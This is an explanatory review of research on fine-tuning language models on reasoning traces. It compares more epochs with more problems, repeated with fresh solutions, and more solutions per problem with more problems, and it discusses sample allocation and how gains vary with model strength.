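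Much of this advantage comes from the model learning to finish its answers. Kopiczko and colleagues allowed 30,000 tokens per answer, three times the length of the longest training example. After one epoch, Olmo3-7B finished only 24% of its answers, compared with 89% after 32 epochs. Unfinished answers usually score zero, which lowered the one-epoch model's GPQA score to 11.5%, less than half of what random guessing would achieve.

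A separate evaluation on the 198 GPQA questions, with four answers to each, shows how much depends on finishing. (Its overall scores are somewhat higher than those in the main results.)

| Epochs | Examples | Finished | Correct, all answers | Correct, finished answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 30.8% | 13.3% | 43.0% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 61.6% | 28.2% | 45.7% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.6% | 40.0% | 40.6% |

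Repetition made no clear difference to accuracy among finished answers. The models may still differ in how well they reason, because the one-epoch model probably finishes easier questions more often, which raises its score in the last column. But if the one-epoch model had guessed at random whenever it ran out of tokens, it would have scored about 31% overall, closing nearly two thirds of the gap to the 16-epoch model. Guessing would not help on AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A similar breakdown for AIME would be useful.

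Another experiment by Kopiczko and colleagues also suggests that the models were learning a format as much as mathematics. They split a set of Qwen3-8B traces by whether the answer was right or wrong, and trained Olmo3-7B on each group. With 16 epochs, the wrong traces gave an average of 34.2% and the right ones 31.6%. They suggested that the wrong traces did better because they came from harder problems. This result isn't a reason to drop the answer check, because in the earlier GPT-4 experiment with short solutions, training on right answers worked far better than training on wrong answers to the same problems.

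### What the epoch experiments vary

The more important limitation for rejection-sampling fine-tuning is that these experiments compare more epochs with more problems, but not with more solutions to the same problem. Each of the 51,200 examples answers a different prompt. The results show that an eighth pass over a trace can help more than a first pass over a trace for a new problem.

More data also helped when the number of epochs stayed the same. After 16 epochs on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B, Olmo3-7B's average was 26.1% with 400 examples and 35.5% with 1,600. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same increase in data raised the average only from 20.6% to 20.8%. Training on 1,600 examples took four times as many updates as training on 400, so not all of the gain with Qwen3-8B's traces comes from the new examples.

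*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) describes a similar test on Qwen3-14B-Base with long traces. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight epochs on 2,500 examples clearly beat one epoch on 20,000. The advantage of repetition is therefore less likely to depend on unusual settings such as the single example per update.

The result reverses with short solutions. In 2023, Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA models on fractions of the human-written GSM8K solutions. In one series of runs, they increased the epochs for the smaller fractions so that every run had the same number of updates.

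| Share of GSM8K | Epochs | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA 2-13B | LLaMA 2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 96 | 9.5 | 17.1 | 27.4 |
| 1/8 | 24 | 17.9 | 28.5 | 38.9 |
| 1/4 | 12 | 21.6 | 36.3 | 46.9 |
| 1/2 | 6 | 29.0 | 43.7 | 57.5 |
| All | 3 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 63.2 |

Here, training on more problems worked much better than training for more epochs, which often gave lower scores than stopping early. With a quarter of the data, LLaMA-7B's score fell from 22.7% after 3 epochs to 21.6% after 12, and LLaMA 2-70B's fell from 57.8% to 46.9%.

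Solution length may explain the difference. GSM8K solutions are short, so a model can learn how to end one in a few passes and then gains less from further repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues offer another explanation, that repetition brings out abilities the pre-trained model already has. That fits the result for the weak LLaMA-7B but not for LLaMA 2-70B, which solved 56.8% of GSM8K without fine-tuning and still lost the most from extra passes.

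### Repeated solutions and later training

All of these accuracies were measured right after training. Released models often go through more fine-tuning, and *Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) tested whether models trained on repeated solutions keep their accuracy afterward.

The setup is close to rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B-Base wrote solutions to competition problems, and Sheikh kept those with the right answer and trained the same model on them. Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a small set of added ones. Each version of the model had 140 updates of 32 examples, 4,480 in all, and only the choice of solutions differed:

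- The repeated-solution model trained on 579 problems with one solution each, about eight times over.
- The fresh-solution model trained on the same 579 problems in the same order and equally often, but with a different correct solution at nearly every visit.
- The many-problems model trained once on one solution to each of 4,480 problems.

Sheikh then trained each model on data unrelated to solving math problems. The mildest version was one epoch on 8,544 everyday instructions at the original learning rate. Two harsher versions used 20 updates at three times that rate, one on instructions and the other on puzzles whose target was an answer without reasoning. Sheikh tested each model on 221 problems from MATH500, always supplying the start of its reasoning.

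| Model | Before further tuning | One epoch of instructions | Harsh, instructions | Harsh, bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | 94.7 | 94.5 | 95.6 | 91.7 |
| Repeated solutions | 95.4 | 86.0 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Fresh solutions | 94.6 | 95.0 | 94.9 | 94.2 |
| Many problems | 94.6 | 94.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

The three trained models had similar accuracy before further tuning. Afterwards, only the one trained on repeated solutions had lost accuracy. In the mildest test, it lost 9.6 points more than the model trained on many problems (95% interval 6.9 to 12.4). The model trained on fresh solutions had seen equally few problems but kept its accuracy, so repeating the same texts must have caused the loss.

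The direction of the effect is better established than its size. When Sheikh repeated the experiment with new sets of problems, the extra loss under the harsh instruction test ranged from 12.6 to 61.1 points across four sets. The extra loss also appeared in a larger Qwen model and in Nemotron 3 Nano, which is from a different family. With long traces written by a stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 95.0% to 33.7% after the harsh instructions and to 1.1% after the bare answers. Fresh traces again prevented the damage.

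After 3.3 passes over the training data, the 9B model was still nearly as robust as the others, but the larger Qwen model and Nemotron each had a clear extra loss in one of the harsh tests. The three epochs common in fine-tuning may therefore be close to the point where some models become fragile.

Five updates on 160 new solutions restored the repeated-solution model's accuracy from 59.3% to 93.9%. Twenty updates on reasoned replies to chat prompts, with almost no mathematics in them, worked equally well. The later training had apparently suppressed the model's habit of reasoning to the end but left its mathematical ability intact. In a milder test with 60 updates, using solutions from the original training for 2 of every 32 examples prevented most of the extra loss, cutting it from 13.1 points to 1.1.

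It is still unclear why repetition makes a model fragile. It may make the model too certain of its most probable tokens. To test this, Sheikh trained another model once on solutions sampled at a low temperature (0.5). That model moved three quarters as far from the pre-trained model, by one measure, as the repeated-solution model did, yet it was not fragile. Either certainty causes fragility only above some threshold, or the repeated texts do some other damage.

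Kopiczko and colleagues had also checked for side effects of repetition. Their models lost less general knowledge after many epochs on 200 examples than after one epoch on a larger set. This doesn't contradict Sheikh's result, because they measured knowledge immediately after training, when Sheikh's models also seemed undamaged.

### Learning a new procedure

In the mathematics experiment, the pre-trained model already solved almost 95% of the test problems, so fresh solutions had little room to raise accuracy. Sheikh therefore repeated the comparison on a task where the model had more to learn, multiplying two five-digit numbers in base 7 within 2,048 tokens. The pre-trained model answered correctly 0.2% of the time. A program wrote the worked solutions, using several methods and orders of steps.

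The model reached 37.9% when trained on one repeated solution to each of 579 problems. It reached about 58% when the solution changed each time a problem was repeated, and 66.3% when trained on 4,480 problems. The first two models were trained on the same problems for the same number of updates, so the 20-point gap between them is the most direct evidence in this section that distinct solutions can help more than repeated ones. However, this result comes from one artificial task, and the model did not generate the solutions itself.

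Training on fresh solutions did not protect the model from losing accuracy during later instruction tuning. A mild round of tuning cut the fresh-solution model's accuracy by a third, a slightly larger proportional loss than the repeated-solution model's. A harsh round reduced all three models to below 0.5%.

### Epochs and duplicates

These findings conflict less once repetition across epochs is separated from duplicates within a training set. Suppose that a problem has $n_i$ paths of kind $i$ in the training set, and training makes $E$ passes. The model then trains on that kind

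$$v_i = E\,n_i$$

times. Deduplication sets every $n_i$ to 1. Extra epochs multiply all the $v_i$ by the same factor, so they keep the balance between kinds and repeat exactly the same texts. Duplicates tip the balance towards the sampler's favourite kinds, but most of them are new wordings.

Yuan and colleagues varied $n_i$ and kept $E$ at 3. With duplicates, LLaMA-7B trained on each problem about 160 times instead of 19, but on each solution text only about three times, not counting any word-for-word copies. This setup is closer to Sheikh's fresh-solution model than to the repeated-solution one. Yuan and colleagues' finding that duplicates added almost nothing is therefore weak evidence about the effect of training for 16 or 32 epochs, and the success of many epochs doesn't justify keeping duplicates.

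Kopiczko and colleagues varied $E$, and their long traces needed several passes before a model reliably finished its answers. These passes may not need to repeat the same texts. Sheikh's results suggest training on the same problems equally often but with a new correct solution each time, which avoided the fragility in mathematics and helped the model learn more in base 7. This needs about eight correct solutions per problem, far fewer than the 53 that LLaMA-7B found in 100 samples. A larger sampling budget could then be useful even if the extra paths all used one method, because they would replace exact repeats.

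Deduplication saves computation when the number of epochs is fixed. If the saved computation is used for more epochs, the model sees exact repeats instead of new wordings. In the LLaMA-7B experiment, about 26 epochs on the deduplicated set would take as many updates as three epochs with all the duplicates. Yuan and colleagues did not run that comparison or test how either model performed after later training.

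It is also unclear whether new wording is enough to help or the method has to change. Sheikh chose the fresh mathematics solutions because they were new samples, regardless of method, while the base-7 solutions varied in wording, method and order at once. Separating these effects would take three training sets on the same problems: one with a single solution repeated eight times, one with eight wordings of the same method, and one with eight different methods.

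## More solutions per problem or more problems

If the number of training examples is fixed, including more solutions per problem means including fewer problems. Eight correct solutions to one problem use as many examples as one solution to each of eight problems.

When no new problems are available, the decision is different, because adding solutions enlarges the training set without leaving anything out. Most of the experiments described so far, including the 2023 scan and the DeepMath test of one solution against three, made this kind of comparison. They show that extra solutions can help, but not whether the same number of new problems would have helped more.

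Sheikh's experiments held the size of the training set fixed and varied the balance between more problems and more solutions per problem. The balance made no difference on competition mathematics, where the model was already close to the highest possible score, but training on more problems worked better for base-7 multiplication, where the model had a procedure to learn.

### The AceReason-Nemotron fit

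*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, is the largest study of whether to add more solutions per problem or more problems. The team built seven training sets, v1 to v7, of mathematics and programming problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The sets ranged from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each set until its accuracy stopped rising.

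The first four sets had one response per problem, so they differed only in the number of problems. From v5 onward, both the number of problems and the number of responses per problem grew. The final set had 383,000 problems with an average of about 5.7 responses each.

To compare the two ways of growing, Liu and colleagues fitted the formula

$$z = a\,\log_2 x + b\,\log_2 y + c,$$

where $x$ is the number of prompts, $y$ is the average number of responses per prompt, and $z$ is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. They got $a = 4.831$ and $b = 2.635$, and concluded that new prompts probably matter more. The formula accounted for 98.9% of the variation in accuracy.

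The researchers standardised both logarithms before fitting, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each coefficient is therefore the gain in accuracy per standard deviation of the logarithm, not per doubling. For the number of prompts, that gain, $a$, is 4.8 points. A quantity that varied more across the seven sets gets a larger coefficient, even if doubling either quantity raises accuracy equally.

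The number of prompts increased by a factor of about 10.6 (3.4 doublings) between the smallest and largest sets, while responses per prompt increased by a factor of 5.7 (2.5 doublings). If the standard deviations are in the same ratio as these ranges, doubling the prompts has about 1.4 times the effect of doubling the responses, not the 1.8 times implied by the printed coefficients.

The gains per doubling are what matter for a training set of fixed size. Call them $\alpha$ for prompts and $\beta$ for responses, and let $N = xy$ be the number of examples. Substituting $y = N/x$ gives

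$$z = (\alpha-\beta)\,\log_2 x + \beta\,\log_2 N + \text{constant}.$$

With $N$ fixed, doubling the prompts and halving the responses per prompt changes accuracy by $\alpha - \beta$. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, the formula always predicts the highest accuracy at one response per prompt, however many prompts there already are. It would therefore miss a best number of responses between the two extremes if one existed.

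The seven data points also don't separate the two effects well. Fitting three parameters to them leaves only four degrees of freedom to test the formula. Four of the seven sets have one response per prompt, so the estimate of $b$ depends on the other three, which also had the most prompts. None of the sets combined few prompts with many responses. The close fit shows that accuracy rose smoothly as the sets grew, but a formula using only the total number of examples might have fitted nearly as well. Liu and colleagues give no standard errors for $a$ and $b$, so it is unclear whether the difference between the two estimates is larger than the noise.

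### The step that mainly added responses

The last step in the series, from v6 to v7, is easier to interpret than the fit because the number of prompts stayed about the same while the average number of responses per prompt nearly doubled. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 41.3% to 49.3%, or 2.4 more problems out of 30. Each score averages 64 attempts at every problem, so luck in sampling the answers explains little of the gain.

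Longer training is also an unlikely explanation. Accuracy levelled off after five or six epochs with either set, so the model trained on v6 had stopped improving from further passes over its data. The additional responses in v7 therefore provided a benefit that repeating the v6 data did not.

Adding 16,000 mathematics prompts between v3 and v4 raised accuracy by 4 points on AIME 2024 and 2 points on AIME 2025, while the step from v6 to v7 needed roughly a million new responses. The large apparent advantage of new prompts may partly reflect the size of v3, which was a much smaller set, because the same number of new examples usually helps a small set more. A fair comparison would start from one set and add either 16,000 prompts or 16,000 responses.

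The advantage of the larger sets shrank after reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, the model trained on v7 led the one trained on v5 by 6.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 1.6 points after it.

### Fixed-size tests with long traces

In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison that the AceReason series lacks. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on training sets of 31,600 examples each, with 1, 4 or 16 DeepSeek-R1 answers per question, which meant 31,600, 7,900 or 1,975 questions.

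Their question sources contained duplicates, so some questions got several answers even when the teacher answered each copy only once. They reran the comparison after removing exact duplicates, and again after also removing near duplicates. The table gives average accuracy on two science benchmarks for models trained on the science questions.

| Duplicate questions removed | 1 answer | 4 answers | 16 answers |
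|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 45.4 | 50.9 |
| Exact copies | 47.5 | 49.6 | 49.7 |
| Near copies too | 49.5 | 46.0 | 48.8 |

Sixteen answers per question scored higher than a single answer in two rows and slightly lower in the third. The reported standard errors are about 1 point or less, but the irregular order of results within the rows suggests that differences of 2 or 3 points can arise by chance between training runs. For mathematics, the best set had four answers per question and the second best had 16. For programming, several combinations gave similar results.

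Using one sixteenth as many questions thus did not clearly hurt performance, although the AceReason fit suggests it would. The two studies used the same teacher and closely related student models, so model differences probably don't explain the disagreement. Guha and colleagues directly varied the split between questions and solutions per question, so their result is better evidence for sets of this size.

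"OpenThoughts: Data Recipes for Reasoning Models" uses 16 answers per question in its final dataset, even for mathematics, because this gives a larger set from the same questions. The 850,000 mathematics examples come from 53,125 questions. The solutions were distilled from a teacher model without checking the answers, so some were wrong.

At the other extreme of dataset size, *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) split 50 examples in three ways. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on correct solutions by QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, and tested it on 256 competition problems with 64 attempts at each.

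| Problems × solutions | pass@1 | Majority vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 × 5 | 21.2 | 33.2 |
| 25 × 2 | 20.9 | 33.6 |
| 50 × 1 | 19.3 | 33.6 |

The 1.9-point spread in pass@1 is small for 256 problems, and the majority votes are almost equal. The spread seems to mean little, since replacing the 50 correct solutions with 50 incorrect ones in another run raised pass@1 by the same amount, from 19.3% to 21.2%.

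Every run used 50 full-batch updates, so the model trained on every solution 50 times. With so few examples, fine-tuning probably taught the model little new mathematics. It probably taught the model to write long, exploratory solutions, a style that ten problems are enough to demonstrate. Solution length mattered more than the split between problems and solutions per problem. Pass@1 rose from 19.7% with solutions of about 2,400 tokens to 23.3% with solutions of about 6,000.

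### Choosing the problems and the solutions

Both studies drew several solutions per problem without checking whether the solutions used different methods. Ju and colleagues checked this with Reasoning Path Divergence (RPD), their measure of how much the steps of two solutions differ. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base for 12 epochs on 300 long solutions, either one for each of 300 problems or three for each of 100.

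The 100 problems and their solutions came from the RPD ranking, while the 300 problems and their solutions were chosen at random. The RPD set raised pass@16 by an average of 2.8 points over three benchmarks and left pass@1 about the same. The largest gain was 5 points on AIME 2024, or 1.5 problems out of 30.

Further runs show how much of this came from having three solutions. The results below are for the 134 problems in the hardest level of MATH500.

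| Training set | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 random problems, 1 random solution | 49.3 | 67.0 | 77.4 |
| 100 random problems, 3 random solutions | 49.1 | 68.7 | 77.2 |
| 100 random problems, 3 solutions chosen by RPD | 50.9 | 68.5 | 77.4 |
| 100 problems chosen by RPD, 3 random solutions | 49.8 | 67.9 | 78.4 |
| 100 problems and 3 solutions chosen by RPD | 52.6 | 71.6 | 79.3 |
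| 225 problems, all 16 solutions, 1 epoch | 47.2 | 66.6 | 77.8 |

With random selection, three solutions per problem did no better than one, which agrees with the results from OpenThoughts and the 50-example test. Choosing the most different solutions to random problems also left pass@16 unchanged, perhaps because many problems in this dataset have only one strategy among their 16 solutions.

The best result needed both kinds of selection, but it is less secure than it looks in the table. Its 1.9-point lead over the one-solution set in pass@16 amounts to 2.5 problems out of 134, well within the uncertainty from the choice of test problems. The comparison also favours the RPD set because only that set had specially chosen problems, and problems with several strategies may be better training material however many solutions are used. A fairer comparison would have been with a set containing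 one solution to each of the 300 highest-ranked problems.

The last row uses 3,600 examples for one epoch, which takes the same number of updates as 300 examples for 12 epochs. This larger set had 12 times as many different solutions but did no better than the small random sets. It covered 225 problems, so the additional solutions were mostly further attempts at the same problems, without selection for quality or method.

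Ju and colleagues also varied the number of RPD-selected solutions per problem, with the number of examples fixed at 300. Pass@16 was 78.0% with two solutions, 79.3% with three, 79.1% with four and 78.5% with five. They recommend three for this dataset, but the pass@16 scores differ by at most two problems, and five solutions gave the best pass@1, 53.9%.

The advantage held after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The model first trained on the RPD set led on all three benchmarks at every number of attempts. Its pass@1 lead on the hardest MATH500 problems was 4.5 points. As before, the runs also differed in how their problems were chosen.

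### Sixteen approaches to 463 questions

The other fixed-size test used solutions that the learner had written itself, which makes it closer to RFT. RRV and colleagues trained Llama 3.2-3B-Instruct on 7,408 correct solutions to GSM8K questions, arranged in one of two ways:

- one solution to each of 7,408 questions;
- 16 solutions to each of 463 questions, every one following a different problem-solving approach from George Pólya.

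After both models went through the same reinforcement learning, the one trained on 463 questions scored higher than the other at every number of attempts. Its relative advantage averaged about 7% across six harder mathematics benchmarks, or roughly 3 points where accuracy is near 45%.

However, the comparison changed more than the split between problems and solutions per problem. The single solutions were ordinary samples, while each Pólya solution came from a prompt with four worked examples of the approach, and the reward model chose it from the correct candidates. The advantage could come from the variety of approaches or from the added prompting and selection. Testing sixteen ordinary samples for each of the 463 questions would have helped to separate these explanations. The accuracy before reinforcement learning would also be useful, since RFT is often the last stage of training.

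### From 1 to 64 approaches per question

In another experiment, RRV and colleagues did measure accuracy before reinforcement learning. They kept the number of questions at 7,112 and increased the number of approaches to each, so the training set grew from about 7,000 examples to as many as 455,000. For comparison, they trained a model with one round of STaR, which uses the model's own greedy solutions. The table gives averages over the six benchmarks.

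| Training data | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.08 | 46.30 |
| STaR | 13.02 | 46.32 |
| 1 approach | 9.25 | 46.92 |
| 2 approaches | 10.19 | 47.38 |
| 4 approaches | 10.40 | 47.04 |
| 8 approaches | 10.76 | 46.80 |
| 16 approaches | 11.29 | 47.67 |
| 32 approaches | 11.48 | 47.98 |
| 64 approaches | 11.50 | 48.17 |

Training on one approach lowered pass@1 by 1.8 points compared with the untrained model. Pass@1 rose steadily with more approaches, but it took 16 to exceed the untrained model. Most of the gain came by that point, and with 64 approaches pass@1 was still 1.5 points below STaR.

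The number of solutions can't explain STaR's lead, because STaR had at most one solution per question. The model trained on one Pólya solution per question scored 3.8 points lower than STaR. A likely reason is that STaR's solutions follow the model's usual approach, which is its most reliable, while the Pólya prompts elicit approaches it would rarely use otherwise. Training on the Pólya solutions makes the model less likely to use its most reliable approach.

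The order is reversed for pass@64, which STaR left unchanged and 64 approaches raised by 1.9 points. The choice of data therefore depends partly on whether the model will get one attempt at a problem or many. RRV and colleagues suggest that STaR's solutions rely on a narrow set of reasoning patterns.

The models trained on several approaches also did better after reinforcement learning. Average pass@64 was 44.2% without prior fine-tuning, 45.7% with STaR, 48.1% with 16 approaches and 47.6% with 64. The benefit depended on the solutions being correct. When the researchers used Pólya-style solutions with wrong final answers, the models ended up scoring below the one with no prior fine-tuning on all six benchmarks, and adding more approaches lowered the average.

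### When the supply of problems has run out

When there are no new problems, the choice is often between adding solutions and training longer on the existing ones. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a test with 90 combinatorics and probability problems, each with 10 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B. The researchers fine-tuned a model seven times, using between 1 and 10 solutions per problem, and counted a problem as solvable if at least one of 16 new attempts was correct. Some problems became solvable only after the model had trained on several solutions.

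The test used the training problems, so it does not measure how well the model handles new ones. The model may have memorized some of the solutions, since it trained on each one 12 times, although reciting about 10,000 tokens from memory is difficult. The runs with more solutions also made more updates. At a batch size of 16, one solution per problem gives about 68 updates and ten give about 675. Extra solutions may still be useful here as preparation for reinforcement learning, which can only reward a model for problems it sometimes solves.

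Varied solutions seem to help more when there are more problems, at least on one maze task. *Exploring Solution Divergence and Its Effect on Large Language Model Problem Solving* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on two versions of a training set for this task, with an average of four solutions per question. The solutions differed a lot from one another in one version and were similar in the other. Increasing the number of questions from 250 to 1,000 improved both models and widened the lead of the one trained on varied solutions.

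### Conditions that favour each choice

New problems help more than extra solutions when each one requires a skill the model lacks. The base-7 experiment fits this description, as does *MuggleMath*, where new problems helped weak LLaMA models more than extra responses to the same problems did.

The balance between more problems and more solutions per problem matters much less when the training data are long traces from a strong teacher. Models trained on a few thousand questions with several answers each have matched models trained on many more questions. This is probably because the models already know much of the mathematics and are mainly learning a way of reasoning that a modest number of problems can demonstrate.

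Training on several solutions per problem is most promising when the solutions use different methods and the model will later get many attempts at each problem or go through reinforcement learning. The evidence is small gains in pass@16 and pass@64, from experiments that also changed how problems were chosen or solutions were produced. Random extra solutions have shown no similar advantage when the training set size is fixed.

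When accuracy doesn't favor either option, the work and computation each requires can decide the choice. RFT needs a reliable answer to every new problem, while another solution to an old problem needs only more sampling. Harder problems also take more sampling. On average, one correct path takes two samples at a 50% pass rate and 50 samples at a 2% pass rate. If only problems with a 2% pass rate remain, the samples needed for one correct path to a new problem could instead produce about 25 correct paths to an old problem with a 50% pass rate, though many of those would be repeats.

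### Dividing the samples between problems

A team can also divide the samples unevenly across problems, so that easy problems do not supply most of the correct paths. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) derives a rule for dividing a fixed number of samples that minimizes how much random sampling affects the training updates.

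Suppose problem $i$ gets $n_i$ samples and has a pass rate of $p_i$, so that it yields $n_ip_i$ correct paths on average. Each correct path gives a gradient, which is the direction and size of the change it would make to the model. Let $G_i$ be the typical size of that gradient. Averaging over more correct paths makes the estimate for the problem less noisy, and its contribution to the variance is at most $G_i^2/(n_ip_i)$. The task is to minimise

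$$\sum_i \frac{G_i^2}{p_i\,n_i} \qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

At the best division, one more sample reduces the total by the same amount wherever it goes. Otherwise, moving a sample from one problem to another would lower the variance. The reduction from one more sample is about $G_i^2/(p_in_i^2)$, and making this equal for all problems gives

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i}}.$$

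A problem gets more samples if it is harder or if its correct paths produce larger gradients, which would change the model more. If two problems have equal gradients, the one with a quarter of the other's pass rate gets twice as many samples.

This rule is a compromise between giving every problem the same number of samples and getting the same number of correct paths for each. Yao and colleagues describe a method by Tong and colleagues (2024) that samples each problem until it has a set number of correct paths, which takes a number of samples proportional to $1/p_i$. The table divides 96 samples among three problems under each policy, assuming equal gradients. Each cell gives the number of samples, then the expected number of correct paths.

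| Pass rate | Equal samples | Lowest variance | Equal correct paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 32 → 20.5 | 14 → 8.8 | 5 → 2.9 |
| 16% | 32 → 5.1 | 27 → 4.4 | 18 → 2.9 |
| 4% | 32 → 1.3 | 55 → 2.2 | 73 → 2.9 |

Aiming for the same number of correct paths per problem uses three quarters of the budget on the hardest problem and yields fewer than nine correct paths across all three. Drawing the same number of samples for each problem yields about 27, and the variance rule yields about 15.

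Followed literally, the variance rule would spend enormous numbers of samples on problems that the model cannot solve or whose reference answers are wrong. Yao and colleagues therefore added a penalty that changes the rule to

$$n_i \propto \frac{G_i}{\sqrt{p_i+\alpha/p_i^{\,\beta-1}}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set its strength. For pass rates well above zero, the added term is small. As the pass rate approaches zero, the term grows and the number of samples falls towards zero. With $\beta = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.0025$, for example, the number of samples peaks at a pass rate of 5% if the gradients are equal.

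The method estimates each problem's pass rate and gradient size from a trial batch, since neither is known in advance. In the experiments, it repeated this every ten updates because both quantities change as the model learns. A small trial batch may contain no correct path for a hard problem. If the pass rate is 5%, the chance of this is 66% with 8 samples and 19% with 32. This fits the researchers' suggestion that using larger trial batches leads the method to spend more of the budget on hard problems.

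They tested the rule in an iterated form of RFT and in the reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Iterated RFT, equal samples | 36.4 | 49.1 |
| Iterated RFT, variance rule | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| GRPO, equal samples | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| GRPO, variance rule | 40.4 | 49.9 |

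The rule added 3.2 points to iterated RFT with the smaller model and almost nothing with the larger one. Yao and colleagues also report that the smaller model learned two to four times as fast, measured in training updates. This measure leaves out the compute used for the trial samples.

The rule may help less in a single round of RFT, because it reduces noise in updates made while the model is still generating its own data, whereas ordinary RFT collects one dataset and then trains on it for several passes. The rule also gives equal value to every correct path to a problem, even one that repeats a path already found. If duplicates are removed, it might be better to direct the next samples to the problems most likely to produce a new kind of path, judging by how many kinds have appeared only once so far.

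## How the gain depends on the strength of the model

Yuan and colleagues concluded that better models benefit less from RFT. This could mean that a stronger sampler produces fewer distinct paths, or that a stronger learner improves less even when the paths are the same. In the first case, a higher temperature or another sampler can make up for the shortage of paths, but neither helps a learner that has little left to learn from them.

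Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, with 100 samples per problem drawn from each model itself, improved the four smaller models by 4.8 to 6.1 points over SFT. LLaMA-33B did not improve, going from 54.6% to 54.5%.

### Memorisation by the sampler

LLaMA-33B's samples were mostly correct but repetitive, with only 2.78 distinct reasoning paths among 88.7 correct ones per problem. Yuan and colleagues attributed this to memorisation. SFT had trained each model on human-written solutions to the same problems it later generated samples for, and the 33B model had apparently learned those solutions well enough to keep repeating them.

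If so, LLaMA-33B should do unusually well on the training problems compared with new ones. The table makes this comparison for all five samplers.

| Sampler | Correct samples on training problems | Accuracy on test problems | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 53.3% | 35.9% | 17.4 points |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 60.8% | 41.6% | 19.2 points |
| LLaMA-13B | 62.5% | 43.0% | 19.5 points |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 71.6% | 50.0% | 21.6 points |
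| LLaMA-33B | 88.7% | 54.6% | 34.1 points |

The training figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.7 and the test figures from greedy decoding, so the gaps between them are only approximate. Still, the jump for LLaMA-33B is large and fits the memorisation explanation well.

Among the other four models, the stronger ones did not produce less varied paths. LLaMA 2-13B's test accuracy is 14 points higher than LLaMA-7B's, yet both produced about 5.3 distinct paths per problem. The evidence in the 2023 data that stronger models sample less varied paths therefore comes from a single model.

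At a temperature of 1.0, LLaMA-33B generated more distinct paths, but 82.4% of its samples were still correct, 28 points above its test accuracy. The higher temperature therefore made the samples more varied without undoing the memorisation. Yuan and colleagues report no training run on these paths, so their results don't show whether the paths would have produced a gain.

Only 6.5% of the paths in the five-model pool were unique to LLaMA-33B, against about 15% for each smaller model, mostly because LLaMA-33B produced few paths. The pool held 13.65 paths per problem, so about 0.9 of LLaMA-33B's 2.78 paths per problem were unique, or a third. For a smaller model, about 2 of 5.25 were unique, or two fifths. A path from LLaMA-33B was thus nearly as likely to be unique as one from a smaller model.

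One could test memorisation directly by splitting the training problems into several parts, fine-tuning LLaMA-33B on all but one, and sampling solutions to the part left out. Yuan and colleagues used such a split when they trained models to revise solutions, but not for RFT. The Gemma2 samplers, which had no such fine-tuning, offer indirect support because the larger one found more unique correct solutions per sample, although it also drew fewer samples.

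### The same paths for seven learners

Testing the learner separately requires training models of different strength on the same paths. Yuan and colleagues did this with seven models of up to 70 billion parameters, using the paths they had pooled from the four smaller models. In the table, "errors removed" is the gain divided by the percentage of test problems the model still got wrong after SFT. The last column gives the same measure for training on the model's own 100 samples per problem.

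| Learner | After SFT | After the pool | Gain | Errors removed, pool | Errors removed, own paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 49.3 | +13.4 | 21% | 9% |
| LLaMA 2-7B | 41.6 | 50.3 | +8.7 | 15% | 10% |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 52.1 | +9.1 | 16% | 11% |
| LLaMA 2-13B | 50.0 | 55.4 | +5.4 | 11% | 10% |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 56.5 | +1.9 | 4% | 0% |
| LLaMA-65B | 59.3 | 59.0 | −0.3 | −1% | – |
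| LLaMA 2-70B | 63.2 | 62.3 | −0.9 | −2% | – |

LLaMA 2-70B gained nothing from rejection-sampling fine-tuning, although it still failed more than a third of a set of grade-school problems. A stronger model has fewer errors left to fix, so its gain in points should shrink to some extent, but that does not fully explain this result. If it did, fine-tuning would have removed the same share of LLaMA 2-70B's errors as of LLaMA-7B's, a gain of 7.7 points.

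The gains at the top of the table partly reflect distillation, because the pool contained paths from models stronger than LLaMA-7B. Distillation can't explain the decline from LLaMA 2-13B upward, where the share of errors removed fell from 11% to about zero even though no learner had a stronger sampler in its pool. However, the samplers also became weaker relative to the learner with each row, so the pool may have been a poor fit for the largest models.

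By contrast, fine-tuning on self-generated paths removed 9% to 11% of the errors made by each of the four smaller models, which had almost equal numbers of distinct paths. Among these four, the stronger models lost about the same proportion of their errors as the weaker ones.

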